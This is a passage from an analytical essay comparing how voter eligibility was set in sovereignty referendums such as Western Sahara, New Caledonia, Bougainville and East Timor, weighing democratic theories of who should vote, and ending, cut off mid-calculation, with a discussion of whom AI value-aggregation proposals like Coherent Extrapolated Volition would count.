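On 2 December 2026 parliament voted 81 to 25 against ratifying the referendum, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *PNG rejects independence for Bougainville region* (2026). Prime Minister James Marape proposed 15 more years of self-government before parliament returned to the question, but Bougainville's president, Ishmael Toroama, said the vote was not final and his government would keep pursuing independence legally, according to Infobae's *Aunque obtuvo más del 97% en un plebiscito, Papúa Nueva Guinea rechaza* (2026).

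## What the cases share, checked against three more votes

Schleswig, New Caledonia and Bougainville all got as far as a vote, and Western Sahara did not. The four places chose and checked their voters in these ways:

| | Western Sahara | Schleswig | New Caledonia | Bougainville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the rule | The UN Secretary-General, starting from a plan both parties had accepted | The Allies, in the Treaty of Versailles | The local parties and France, in the 1998 accord | The two governments, under the 2001 peace agreement |
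| Criteria | Presence in 1974, close family of someone present, a father born there, or tribe plus past residence | Birth, long residence or expulsion | The 1998 electorate, Kanak status, birth or descent plus local ties, or 20 years' residence | Six months' residence, or a clan or family tie |
| Cut-off date and years before the vote | 1974, 17 years before the planned vote | 1 January 1900, 20 years | End of 1994 for residence alone, 24 to 27 years | Six months before enrolling |
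| Non-resident voters | Refugees and others who met a criterion | Natives and expelled people, nearly a quarter of the northern vote | No separate category, since everyone had to be on the local general roll | 12,715 people, 6% of the roll |
| Proof | Census entry or papers, otherwise two sheikhs' testimony | Mostly birth records | Birth certificates and old rolls, with some judgement about local ties | Ward registers and neighbours, with a witness for non-residents |
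| Appeals | About 134,000 filed, none decided | Complaints about displayed lists, all within 25 days | Ordinary courts, which ruled within weeks in 1998 | Objections with a deposit, then a court |
| Outcome | No vote | Two votes that fixed the border | Three votes, the last one boycotted | 97.7% for independence; parliament voted 81 to 25 against ratifying it in December 2026 |

The eligibility criteria do not explain why three of these territories voted and one did not. Western Sahara's cut-off date was closer to its planned vote than the dates in Schleswig and New Caledonia were to theirs. Its rules let many people vote from outside the territory, but so did Schleswig's, and the border there still followed the result. New Caledonia gave a vote to some people because a parent was born there, and this caused far less trouble than Western Sahara's similar rule about fathers. The difference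 more likely comes from how the parties reached the rule, how officials applied it, or what each side stood to lose.

### Five possible explanations

A side accepts a voter roll if it takes part in the vote and does not later reject the result because of who was on the roll. By that standard, both sides accepted the rolls in Schleswig, in Bougainville, and in New Caledonia in 2018 and 2020. The 2021 boycott in New Caledonia was about the date of the vote, not the roll.

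A roll may need a power strong enough to impose it, but if that power cares about the result, the other side may still not accept the roll. The Allies had that power in Schleswig, where Germany had lost the war and its troops had to leave before the vote. France has it in New Caledonia too, but the residence rule of 1987 led to a boycott, and the bill of 2024 led to riots. France was not neutral there. President Macron welcomed the 2020 vote to stay French "with a deep sense of recognition", according to the Lowy Institute's *New Caledonia vote lost yet independence advocates claim win*. Fisher (2022), in *France and New Caledonia*, judges that France seemed less impartial in handling the third vote than the first two.

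It may also help to agree on the rule before anyone knows how many voters each side will have. The parties in New Caledonia agreed in 1988 to close the electorate to later arrivals, 30 years before the first vote, and the two sides in Bougainville settled most of their rule 18 years before theirs. The Kanak parties knew in 1988 that most settlers opposed independence, but they could not know how the two groups would compare in size a generation later.

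But Morocco and Polisario had also agreed early, in 1988, to base the electorate on the Spanish census. They had not agreed what to do about people the census had missed, and they later disputed which of those people could vote. An early agreement therefore seems to help only if it covers the people whose eligibility would otherwise be disputed.

Documents are another possible explanation. A committee in Skodborg could check a birth record, while the commission in Western Sahara often had to choose between the testimony of two sheikhs. Bougainville complicates this explanation, because its ward recorders relied heavily on what neighbours knew. But dozens of people there could contradict a false answer about who had lived in a village for the past six months, whereas few people in Western Sahara could contradict an old man about a birth in 1920. Whether people outside one party's control can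 check the evidence may matter more than what kind of evidence it is.

Appeals also have to end, so at some point a decision stands even if it is wrong. New Caledonia held its 1998 vote before the last appeals were decided, which was hard on the people who had filed them but kept a few cases from delaying everyone else. Western Sahara had no deadline after which the vote would go ahead with appeals still pending.

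Finally, a roll may succeed because no party would be better off without a vote. Morocco was better off without one, because it already held most of Western Sahara and kept it as long as nobody voted. Germany could not have kept northern Schleswig by refusing to take part. Papua New Guinea could allow the vote in Bougainville because its parliament would still make the final decision. New Caledonia would have stayed French without a referendum, but its loyalists expected to win and had reason to fear a return to the violence of the 1980s.

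This last explanation is about the stakes, so it would apply even if the eligibility rule were perfect. Every voter roll contains some mistakes, and a party that wants to avoid the vote can always find them.

### When can disputed voters change the result?

Suppose officials add C disputed people to the roll. A share t of them votes, and a share s of those who vote backs the side that lost. That side gains C × t × s votes, and its opponents gain C × t × (1 − s). The difference is

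C × t × (2s − 1).

The result changes only if this number is larger than the winning margin. For example, if officials add 1,000 people, 80% of them vote and 70% of those back the losing side, that side gains 560 votes and its opponents gain 240, which closes the gap by 320. If s is below one half, the number is negative and the new voters widen the gap. When officials remove people, the sign reverses, so the losing side gains if those removed would mostly have voted against it.

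In New Caledonia's 2020 referendum, 81,503 people voted against independence and 71,533 for it, a margin of 9,970 votes on a turnout of 85.69%, according to Wikipedia's *2020 New Caledonian independence referendum*. About 34,000 people on the general roll could not vote on independence. If they had all been eligible and had voted at the same rate, just over 67% of their votes would have had to be for independence to reverse the result. That is very unlikely, since only 47% of those who voted chose independence and most of the excluded people had arrived after 1994. If 20% of their votes had been for independence, the margin against it would have grown to about 27,500.

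Narrowing the roll would have had the opposite effect. If the law had excluded another 15,000 people, about 8% of the roll, and nine in ten of the voters among them had opposed independence, the Yes side would have won by about 300 votes. France accepted that it could not limit the vote to one ethnic community, but an earlier arrival date would have been the same kind of rule as the one it used. Ballots do not record when voters arrived, so nobody can say which date would have been early enough to change the result.

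In 1988 the Kanak parties accepted that existing settlers would vote, and that concession may therefore have decided the 2020 referendum. Excluding later arrivals almost certainly did not change the result, because on these numbers the loyalists, who complained more about the roll, would also have won under a wider rule.

The 25,881 registered voters who did not vote could also have changed the result, but only if about 69% of them had favoured independence. Eligibility rules are only one influence on who votes.

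A party has to estimate all of this in advance, and the margin can change a lot between votes. IACL-AIDC Blog's *New Caledonia Rejects Once Again Full Independence* (2020) reports that New Caledonia voted 78,734 to 60,199 against independence in 2018, a margin of 18,535. To reverse that result, about 83% of the excluded people would have had to back independence. Two years later, under the same rule, the margin was 8,565 votes smaller.

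In Bougainville, independence won by 173,885 votes. At the actual turnout of 87.6%, officials would have had to add about 198,500 people to the roll to close that gap, even if every additional voter had chosen autonomy.

The calculation assumes that everyone else votes as before, which is wrong if a dispute leads one side to stay away. The Conversation's *New Caledonia votes to stay with France* reports that nobody voted in 2021 in Tiendanite, the home village of the Kanak leader Jean-Marie Tjibaou, who negotiated the 1988 accord. The margin that year is therefore a very poor guide to how many disputed voters it would have taken to change the result of a referendum in which both sides voted.

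### Tacna–Arica, 1926

Chile took the provinces of Tacna and Arica from Peru in the War of the Pacific. Under the peace treaty of 1883, Chile would govern them for ten years, after which a popular vote would decide which country got them. The treaty did not say who could vote.

Chile and Peru argued for decades about who could vote, according to the arbitration award in the United Nations' *Tacna-Arica Question (Chile/Peru)*. Peru first wanted only Peruvians to vote, while Chile wanted all the inhabitants to. In 1912 they settled on everyone born in the provinces, plus Chileans and Peruvians who had lived there for three years. The same plan postponed the vote until 1933, which supports the idea that agreement is easier when the vote is far away. The plan was never carried out, and in 1922 the two governments asked the president of the United States to arbitrate.

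In March 1925 Calvin Coolidge ruled that the vote should go ahead. Men aged 21 could take part if they were born in the provinces or had lived there for two years by 20 July 1922, the day the two countries signed the arbitration agreement. They also had to own land there or be able to read and write. Soldiers, police and officials could not qualify through residence while serving. Coolidge admitted natives wherever they lived, partly so that expelled Peruvians could vote without an investigation of each expulsion. Appeals would go to a commission with one Chilean, one Peruvian and an American chairman, and Coolidge could hear some cases himself.

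In a complaint the State Department published, Peru objected that a Chilean could vote after two years' residence, while a Peruvian born outside the territory who had lived there just as long could not if Chile had expelled him. The larger difficulty was that Chile still ran the territory. The commission demanded that Chile withdraw part of its army and meet other conditions (State Department, *Resolution Adopted by the Plebiscitary Commission on November 2, 1925*, 1925). It set the vote for 15 April 1926, then postponed every date by 15 days.

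By March, Peru wanted to postpone the vote indefinitely. Chile wanted to hold it and let Coolidge annul the result if necessary. Kellogg wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Chile (Collier)* that General William Lassiter, the American chairman, believed that Chile had failed to meet the conditions and that a fair vote was impossible. In June Lassiter declared that the vote could not take place.

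Peru also had a reason to prefer this outcome. Llanos Sierra (2011), in *El reino chileno del terror*, writes that the Peruvian authorities expected to lose because they thought Chile had driven out so many of their supporters. A defeat would have ended Peru's claim. Under a 1929 settlement, Peru got Tacna back and Chile kept Arica, according to Infoplease's *Tacna-Arica Controversy*.

Peru's complaints of intimidation had some basis. Coolidge rejected Peru's claims of mass expulsion, but he had found that informal expulsions considerably outnumbered the 52 that Chile admitted. American opinion did lean against Chile, however. Of 440 newspaper articles that Llanos Sierra examined, 88 presented Chile negatively and only 11 opposed Peru's position. Even Sarah Wambaugh, the scholar of plebiscites, supported the Peruvian side in Arica.

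### Abyei, 2011

Abyei lies on the border between Sudan and South Sudan. The 2005 peace agreement that ended Sudan's civil war promised Abyei's people a vote on which side to join. The Ngok Dinka live there permanently and mostly favoured the South. The Misseriya, Arab herders whose leaders sided with the government in Khartoum, bring their cattle to Abyei for about half of each year.

The Government of Sudan's *Abyei Referendum Act 2009* (2010) set the vote for 9 January 2011. Members of the Ngok Dinka community and "other Sudanese residing in Abyei Area" could vote (Citizenship Rights in Africa, *Abyei Area Referendum Act 2009*, 2010). A referendum commission would decide what counted as residing there.

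The southern party argued that the Misseriya were nomads and could not vote, while the ruling party in Khartoum refused to hold a referendum without them. This was the boundary problem again in a slightly different form. The parties had left the question of who could vote to a commission, but ReliefWeb reports that they never set it up because they disagreed about the answer.

Both positions had some basis. Under Bougainville's six-month rule, a herder who enrolled at the end of the grazing season might have qualified. But the Small Arms Survey, a research organisation, reports that the Ngok also feared that many Misseriya who never came to Abyei would register. Independent Catholic News reports that in a later dispute, about a vote planned for October 2013, Misseriya leaders said they would move to Abyei for the whole year to take part. Morocco had used much the same tactic in Western Sahara.

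The Ngok held their own referendum that October and chose South Sudan, but neither government recognised it. One side can hold a vote with a voter list it likes, but no one else has to accept that list.

### East Timor, 1999

On 15 July 1999 the United Nations published its first provisional voter list for Western Sahara, after almost five years of work. The next day it started registering voters in East Timor, a former Portuguese colony that Indonesia had invaded in 1975, and it finished in 22 days.

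Indonesia's president had announced in January 1999 that his government would propose letting East Timor go if its people rejected autonomy within Indonesia. He wanted a result in time for a new national assembly later that year. Indonesia, Portugal and the United Nations agreed on the electorate on 5 May. The United Nations' *Agreement Regarding the Modalities for the Popular Consultation of the East Timorese* (1999) let anyone aged 17 or over vote if they or a parent were born in East Timor, or if they were married to such a person. A Javanese trader who had lived in Dili, the capital, for twenty years could therefore vote only if he was married to someone who qualified by birth or parentage.

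The rule on parents was broader than the one Polisario had opposed, because it counted mothers as well as fathers and did not mention tribes. There were 200 registration centres in the territory and others in 13 cities abroad. Officials would display the lists for five days, and an electoral commission would make a final decision on challenges before polling day.

The United Nations' *Question of East Timor* (1999) gives 446,666 registered voters but 446,953 ballots cast, so the first number must be wrong or incomplete. Pereira Gomes (2002), in *Timor Leste*, gives 451,796 registered voters, which fits a turnout of 98.9%. On 30 August, 344,580 people voted against autonomy and 94,388 voted for it. At the same turnout, officials would have had to add about 253,000 supporters of autonomy to the roll to reverse that result, more than half the number already registered.

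Pro-Indonesian militias attacked UN offices and independence supporters during the preparations, and the United Nations reported that Indonesian soldiers and police backed the militias. Kofi Annan knew conditions were not safe everywhere, but he went ahead because he feared a long delay might mean no vote at all. Registration itself was mostly peaceful. A commission of three independent jurists reviewed complaints about the vote and found it fair. After the result, the militias destroyed towns and drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. The Indonesian assembly recognised the result in October.

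### Which explanations survive

The table below scores all seven votes against the five explanations. New Caledonia's entry covers 2018 and 2020 only.

| Vote | A power able to impose the rule | Full agreement before registration | Evidence others could check | An appeal with an end | No government or party with the power to block gained by blocking | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schleswig | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
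| New Caledonia | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Bougainville | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| East Timor | No | Yes | Not specified in the agreement | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Western Sahara | No | Partly | Often not | No | No | No |
| Tacna–Arica | No | No | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| Abyei | No | Partly | Never tested | Never tested | No | No |

A vote can take place without a power able to impose the rule, as in Bougainville and East Timor. Such a power may still substitute for agreement, as in Schleswig, but it needs control of the territory as well as authority over the rule. Coolidge could write a rule for Tacna and Arica that bound both countries, yet Chilean soldiers and officials controlled the place where people would register. A *Washington Post* editorial quoted by Llanos Sierra criticized the award at the time for leaving one party in possession. One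 party's possession does not by itself prevent a vote, since Indonesia was also in charge of security in East Timor and the vote took place.

Agreeing early on who may vote seems to matter less than it first appeared. The East Timor agreement came less than four months before the vote, and in Schleswig the parties never agreed on the rule. In Western Sahara and Abyei, the parties reached an agreement but put off the question of who belonged, and the later answer could decide the winner. Settling that question in the agreement seems more useful than reaching an agreement early.

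Coolidge's award for Tacna and Arica provided for good evidence and a final appeal, but these were not enough to bring about a vote. They still matter for speed, and all four votes that took place had a procedure that could finish before polling day. In Western Sahara, a vague rule of proof and endless appeals would probably have delayed the referendum by years even if both parties had wanted it.

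The blocking explanation fits all seven cases and also shows why some of the other explanations help. A victorious army can make it pointless to block a vote, and a parliamentary veto over the result makes the vote less dangerous to the government that might lose it. The explanation goes beyond the familiar point that an occupying power prefers delay, because in Tacna and Arica, Peru wanted to stop the vote even though it did not hold the territory. In East Timor, the militias would have been better off without a vote, but the government in Jakarta had decided to hold one quickly.

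This explanation is also the easiest to make fit after the event, because we usually infer that a party gained by blocking a vote from the fact that it blocked one. We have separate evidence for Western Sahara, where both sides changed their attitude when they saw the partial results, and for Peru, which expected to lose. For Abyei we have only what the parties said and did. If the votes in New Caledonia and East Timor had collapsed, we could reasonably have entered "no" for them instead of "probably".

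Seven cases would prove little even if the scoring were objective. A feature assigned at random to four of the seven cases has a 1 in 35 chance of matching exactly the four votes that took place. Someone who tries five unrelated features of this kind therefore has about a 13% chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck. The real explanations are even harder to tell apart because they are related. Two parties that both want a vote will tend to write a complete agreement and accept a short appeal.

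The seven cases are also not a random sample of the hundreds of votes on sovereignty. Western Sahara, Tacna–Arica and Abyei are well known because their referendums failed. The cases can rule out simple claims, such as that a broad descent rule makes a referendum unworkable or that a neutral arbitrator is enough to save one, but they cannot show how often an electoral roll would succeed if its makers followed the best practice in every column.

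## Principles for choosing the voters, tested on the cases

A voter list can work in practice and still be unfair. Political theorists disagree about who ought to vote, and three invented people show where their answers conflict. Suppose Western Sahara had voted in late 2007, about the earliest date possible under Baker's 2003 plan.

Salka was born in a refugee camp near Tindouf in 1978, two years after her parents fled Smara. She has never seen Western Sahara. Youssef was born in Laayoune in 1979 to parents who had moved there from Casablanca in 1977, and he has never lived anywhere else. Mariem lives in Mauritania, just across the southern border, and sells vegetables trucked through the territory. She would lose her livelihood in a new war, and might lose it if a new customs post opened.

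### Can democratic theory answer at all?

The political theorist Frederick Whelan (not the Whelan cited earlier on Versailles) argued in 1983 that democracy cannot determine who should vote, because it is only a way for an existing group to make decisions. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, quotes his claim that the problem is "insoluble within the framework of democratic theory" but disagrees. On Whelan's view, whether Salka, Youssef or Mariem votes depends on something other than democracy, such as a treaty or a bargain.

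France came close to holding a vote on who could vote in New Caledonia with its national referendum of 1988. But that referendum let the whole French electorate decide, which raised the same question about who should vote in the national referendum.

If democracy is only a procedure, it is hard to object to any list of voters. Joseph Schumpeter accepted this in 1942, arguing that a people could define itself by race or sex and still be democratic. Robert Dahl replied that Britain would then arguably have been a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. Arrhenius, in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, answers Whelan by distinguishing democracy as a decision method from democracy as an ideal, and Song argues similarly. Even though the first voters cannot be chosen by a vote, we can reject some lists because they violate the ideal of political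 equality.

The reply is sound but limited. Equality rules out a list that excludes women, but it does not settle whether Salka and Youssef both belong among the people who are to be equal.

### Everyone the decision affects

Many people first think that those who bear the consequences of a decision should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the appeal of this principle to the wish for some control over decisions that significantly affect one's life. In 1970, Dahl called it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. It gives all three people a claim, including Mariem.

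But Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, point out that one must first decide which interests count, and whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect them. Robert Goodin showed in 2007 that if only the people actually affected may vote, organisers must know the result before they can decide who votes, yet the result depends on who votes. Mariem, for example, may lose her business if independence wins, but she may lose nothing if integration with Morocco wins, because no new customs post would appear.

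Goodin avoided the circularity by giving a vote to anyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any possible question. Song explains that this would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on every question, which Goodin accepted. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that his is the only coherent reading of the principle, but concludes that the principle then cannot draw boundaries, which is what theorists wanted it for.

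Goodin thought including too many people did less harm than including too few. If the people with nothing at stake voted at random, their votes would probably cancel out. Ben Saunders, in the collection edited by Ziegler and colleagues, objects that nobody can trust them to vote at random.

With a world electorate, the defence fails even if outsiders do vote at random. As more people vote at random, the lead they give one side shrinks as a share of the total but grows in number of votes. In the earlier example, independence leads 55% to 45% on the provisional Western Sahara roll, or by about 8,640 votes. If a million outsiders also vote at random, they will typically give one side a lead of about a thousand votes, and independence still wins. If five billion do, that lead will typically be around 50,000 votes, and independence will lose about 45% of the time.

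Rainer Bauböck and Daniel Weinstock, both in the same collection, note that secession would affect everyone in the existing state, so the principle would let the rest of the country outvote the region that wants to leave. Under the principle, Moroccans would have decided Western Sahara's future and the English would have decided Scotland's.

Some defenders would weight votes by how much each person has at stake. This might give Salka and Youssef a full vote each and Mariem a small fraction of one. Song doubts that weighting would narrow the electorate much, and notes that many Latin Americans might deserve more say over American trade policy than many Americans. Officials would also have to measure each person's stake, and the commission in Western Sahara had trouble establishing even where people's fathers were born.

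David Miller's more practical proposal would let foreigners send representatives to speak before a decision, without giving them a vote. Algeria had a similar chance to be heard when it sent Baker a memorandum opposing his 2001 draft. None of the seven territories gave anyone a vote merely because the outcome would burden them. A hearing seems a reasonable answer to Mariem's claim.

### Everyone subject to the laws

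By 1989 Dahl preferred a narrower test, under which every adult subject to a government and its laws belongs to its electorate, with exceptions such as people passing through. As Song explains the reasoning, a law backed by force limits people's control over their own lives, so the state owes them a part in making it. Youssef easily passes this test, since he lives under Moroccan police and courts and will live under whichever government wins. Salka seems to fail it, because she lives in a camp in Algeria.

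Yet she lives there partly because a mined wall and the Moroccan army stand between her and Smara. In 2008 Arash Abizadeh argued that a border coerces the foreigners it keeps out as well as the citizens behind it, so both should have a say in how the state controls it. That argument would give Salka a claim, and probably Mariem too. In *On the demos and its kin* (2012), he described the people who make up a democracy as "in principle unbounded".

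Song considers several arguments for stopping this expansion and finds none convincing. One is that foreigners can avoid a state's border controls by staying at home, whereas residents cannot avoid its laws. She answers that foreigners are subject to the threat of force at the border whether or not they travel, and that most citizens never consented to their own state's laws either.

Borders aside, the principle amounts to a residence rule, and the one-year rule in Baker's 2001 draft came closest to it. As that draft showed, whoever controls a territory can change who is subject to its laws. A defender of the principle could reply that the laws bind Youssef however his parents arrived, and that he should not have to live under a government chosen only by others. This argument is strong for ordinary elections but weaker for a single vote on which state the territory belongs to, because Youssef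 could still vote in every later election if the new state made him a citizen.

Weinstock would require both legal residence in the region and citizenship of the larger state, because he thinks these show commitment to the place better than ancestry does. But the larger state decides who gets its citizenship. Only Canadian citizens could vote in Quebec's 1995 independence referendum, which the Yes side lost with 49.5%. Vincent Laborderie, another contributor to the collection, reports that Canada naturalised 43,850 people in Quebec that year, 87% more than in 1993, and 11,500 of them in the month before the vote. The Canadian government denied that it had planned this.

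### Scotland and the meaning of a stake

Bauböck's stakeholder principle gives a say to people whose life prospects are tied to a community's future. The tie must be lasting, and Mariem has no such tie because only her business depends on the territory. Salka and Youssef both seem to have one, although Salka's is to a home she has never lived in.

Two people who started from this principle reached opposite conclusions about Scotland's 2014 referendum. The British and Scottish governments had agreed in October 2012 to use the electorate for the Scottish Parliament, which consisted of residents who were British, Irish, other EU or qualifying Commonwealth citizens. The Scottish side then extended the vote to 16- and 17-year-olds.

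Ruvi Ziegler wanted votes for the Scottish-born emigrants who would have become citizens at independence, because they had a lifelong interest in whether the state came into being. Bauböck, whose principle Ziegler was borrowing, disagreed because a self-governing region and an independent state are different kinds of community, with different members. The emigrants could not vote in Scottish elections before the referendum and would remain unable to after a No vote. He argued that including them would treat the new state as if it already existed, though the referendum was being held to decide whether it should.

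Ziegler was unconvinced. He asked why the people who create a state should differ from its first citizens, and he thought it odd to choose voters from a list of favoured nationalities. He was right about the list, which gave a vote to a Pole who had recently moved to Glasgow but not to an American who had spent thirty years there.

A birth rule would also have produced odd results. Jure Vidmar saw no reason why a woman born in Edinburgh by chance to English parents, who has always lived in England, should have a better claim to vote than a Pole whose children go to school in Scotland. Jo Shaw thought that a register based on birth or past residence would have been very expensive and possibly inaccurate. Schleswig's committees compiled such a register in 25 days, but for a much smaller population.

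Bernard Ryan gave the best practical argument for the residence rule. Both governments had accepted it, and using an existing electorate avoided any suspicion that someone had picked the voters for their opinions. Many people would have assumed that emigrants would vote for the Union, so adding them could have cast doubt on a narrow No.

Bauböck has the stronger case on Scotland, where both sides already recognised the elected parliament's electorate. But his argument depends on having such an electorate, and Western Sahara did not have one.

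### When a government has changed the population

Bauböck makes an exception for such places. He distinguishes a referendum held by consent, as in Scotland, from one that remedies a serious wrong. A region may have a right to secede without the state's agreement if the state has violated its people's fundamental rights, abolished their self-government, or used expulsion and settlement to change who lives there. His example is Kosovo's 1991 vote, held after Slobodan Milošević abolished its autonomy.

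In a remedial referendum, Bauböck would let the future citizens vote, including exiles if organisers can register them. He would not let organisers exclude legitimate residents because of their ethnicity, but he would let them exclude recent settlers whom the state had brought in to alter the population.

Salka clearly gets a vote under this principle. Youssef's case is harder, because his parents may be settlers of the kind Bauböck means, but he is 28 and was born in the territory. Western Sahara's 1991 criteria would have excluded him permanently. New Caledonia's referendum rule came closer to the principle, because it excluded late arrivals but admitted adults who were born there and had their lives there.

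Excluding Youssef would penalize him for what a government did before he was born, but if he can vote, the next government will learn that it can keep a territory by settling families there and waiting. Both objections are serious, but how much they conflict depends on when the vote is held. In January 1992, when the United Nations first planned to hold the referendum, children born after the Green March were 16 at most. A rule admitting anyone born in the territory would have given no votes to the settlers' children born there, because they were all too young to vote. By late 2007, it would have admitted all those born up to 1989.

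A rule that leaves out settlers but admits their children at 18 gives an occupying state no new voters for 18 years. That seems a fair compromise if the vote takes place on time. If it doesn't, each year of delay adds voters whom the occupying state probably expects to support it, so the agreement should also limit how long that state can delay the vote.

Someone also has to decide which referendums are remedial. Guy Laforest and Eric Montigny, writing about Quebec for Ziegler and colleagues, ask what follows if a government has greatly reduced a region's self-rule without abolishing it. Bauböck's account gives no clear answer, and the two sides would surely describe the same history differently.

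### A community that already exists

Miller and Song think an electorate should be a lasting community whose members trust one another. Song argues that democracy needs political equality, which includes both legal rights and a real chance to use them. States provide the courts, public services and redistribution of wealth that this requires. Political equality also requires people to listen to opponents and pay to support the poor, which they are more willing to do if they feel some solidarity. An electorate that changed with every question could not build that solidarity, and representatives would not know whom they answered to. Song would therefore use the borders of existing states to set the limits of the electorate, and use the other principles only to adjust it.

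The evidence on whether small electorates work better is mixed. Turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta, but a 2006 statistical study found that larger countries did slightly better on two measures of democracy. Song gives the study's finding little weight because one of those measures rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, at least a century before women could vote there.

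Her theory has a more serious problem in a referendum on secession, because the voters are deciding the border itself. Song accepts that there can be good reasons to redraw borders, such as past injustice, but those reasons don't determine who should vote on redrawing them. If the existing state is Morocco, all Moroccans vote. If the community is the population of the territory, Youssef votes and Salka does not. If the test is solidarity, the camps around Tindouf, where refugees had lived together for three decades by 2007, might meet it at least as well as Laayoune. There was plainly very little trust between the camps and Laayoune.

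*On the demos and its kin* also objects that the search for a people who exist before politics ends in defining them by culture and then by ethnicity. Song can reply that she does not rely on shared ancestry, since people who live under the same institutions can come to trust each other. Scotland offers some support for this reply. Two weeks before the vote, Shaw observed that confining it to residents had given them "a powerful sense of common destiny", and that some had cancelled their postal votes so they could vote in person. This was only her impression, and Scotland had already had its own parliament for fifteen years.

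### Where the principles part

| Principle | Salka, refugee born in exile | Youssef, settlers' son born there | Mariem, neighbour | Closest actual rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy gives no answer | Depends on the bargain | Depends on the bargain | Depends on the bargain | Schleswig, where the Allies decided |
| Everyone affected | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Everyone subject to the laws | No, unless being kept out counts | Yes | No, unless border controls count | Baker's 2001 draft |
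| Lasting stake | Yes | Yes | No | Baker's 2003 plan |
| Remedy for conquest or settlement | Yes | Disputed | No | New Caledonia's referendum rule |
| Existing community | Depends which community | Yes, if it is the territory | No | Scotland in 2014 |

Only the affected-interests principle clearly gives Mariem a vote, and no actual rule did. The main disagreement is about Salka and Youssef. Baker's 2003 plan would have admitted both, and so would East Timor's rule, which counted people born in the territory and their children. Both have claims that are hard to refuse, and leaving one out usually means favoring one side's supporters. Including both seems best, even though it lets an occupying state gain something from its settlers.

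Parties to a dispute rarely choose a principle this way. Laborderie thinks that independence movements usually do better when only citizens living in the region can vote, and that both camps tend to know this. Before the 2006 referendum in Montenegro, which had only about 460,000 voters, Serbia gave the Venice Commission a list of 260,000 Montenegrin citizens living in Serbia, most of whom would probably have voted against independence.

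Saunders suggests leaning towards a generous franchise, because people with a vote can choose not to use it, as some did in Scotland. Derek McGhee and Emilia Pietka-Nykaza interviewed Polish migrants there, and one of them, Jan, had decided not to vote out of respect for his hosts. But such restraint is less likely among people who, unlike Jan, were brought in to vote, such as the 40,000 people Morocco moved into Western Sahara.

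## Whom existing proposals for AI deference would count

Some writers on AI would have a superintelligence do what humanity chooses, or what humanity would choose after learning and thinking more, rather than carry out its developer's wishes or follow a fixed moral code. Its designers would still have to tell it who counts as humanity.

### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known plan of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would not get him what he wants. Under the plan, a superintelligence would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had developed further together. It would act on the wishes that agree and leave open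 the questions on which people would still differ.

Nobody votes under this plan, and the system might not need to model each person in detail. Yudkowsky thinks it could be enough to predict, with 99% confidence, that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something. He would start by counting "humanity's billions as they exist today" and let the majority's predicted wishes decide whether to include chimpanzees later.

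Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" includes everyone because he thinks the programmers have no right to a larger vote than anybody else. To test this, he imagines al-Qaeda members writing the system, asks what advice he would want them to follow, and then follows it himself. He would not want them to consult only Muslims, just as they would not want him to consult only people like himself, but both could accept a rule that includes the whole world.

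Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers a narrower starting group, the adults alive when the AI is created. Others could join if those adults were predicted to want it, and people left out at first might still do well if the adults cared about them. Bostrom thinks borderline cases such as fetuses are too few to affect the outcome much. He is probably right about fetuses, but starting with only adults would leave out some 2.4 billion people under 18.

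Both plans deal with the boundary problem by making the first list provisional. This helps if the people on the list are generous enough to add others, but they could also remove people. Yudkowsky accepts that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to include a bill of rights to prevent this, because he expects he would get some of the rights wrong. He would rely instead on someone with an off switch. He also concedes that different starting points might lead to different final arrangements, each acceptable by its own standards. A group that began with one country's citizens might go on preferring them, however carefully it reflected.

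### Why people now alive?

Yudkowsky defends the starting group at more length in a later page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, last updated in 2023. He would leave other mammals out at first because humans can add them if that turns out to be right, and because animals might have preferences we would regret including. But he sees that the same two arguments would let the AI's builders leave out everyone except themselves.

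He therefore relies mostly on a third, political argument. Living people can support the project, oppose it or resent being left out, but animals and the dead cannot. His example of the dead is the physicist Leo Szilard. "Everyone alive" is also a Schelling point, a choice people can settle on without much bargaining because it stands out.

The political argument does not cover everyone Yudkowsky wants to include, since newborns and members of uncontacted tribes cannot withdraw support from an AI project. He includes them because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind, because they will live in the future the system shapes, and because relatives might take offence. These are decent reasons, but the second applies at least as well to a child born next year, whom his rule leaves out.

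"Everyone alive" also needs a cut-off date. About 130 million people are born each year, so a year's delay would change the list considerably. Adding supporters through births would be hard, because having children is slow and their opinions are difficult to determine in advance, but removing opponents is quicker. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that someone could try to change what an AI takes society to want by changing who makes up society, through fertility policy or even genocide.

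### A veto for the builders

Yudkowsky worries that most people might be selfish even after reflection. They might, for example, allow the enslavement of artificial minds if they expected to be the owners. His later plan therefore adds a second electorate of people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed.

The system would first work out what everyone would want, then predict whether the contributors would approve of the result. If they would not, it would start again with all living humans, but discard the parts of their decision-making that would lead them to ignore everyone else if they had the power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the system would shut down.

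The contributors could block a plan but not rewrite it, which is much better than letting them choose the future themselves. But only they would have a veto, and weighting it by contribution would favour the funders and engineers of whichever project built a superintelligence first. A major funder would be counted in both electorates, while a fisherman in Bangladesh would be counted in only one.

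Including everyone carries a risk of its own, which depends on how the system combines their wishes. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a problem with one bargaining scheme, in which a randomly chosen person gets to decide everything if the bargaining fails. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to make everyone else suffer, and that the suffering would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. Score a good future as 1, no future as 0 and the suffering as −100. For everyone else, the value of letting the bargaining fail is then

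0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

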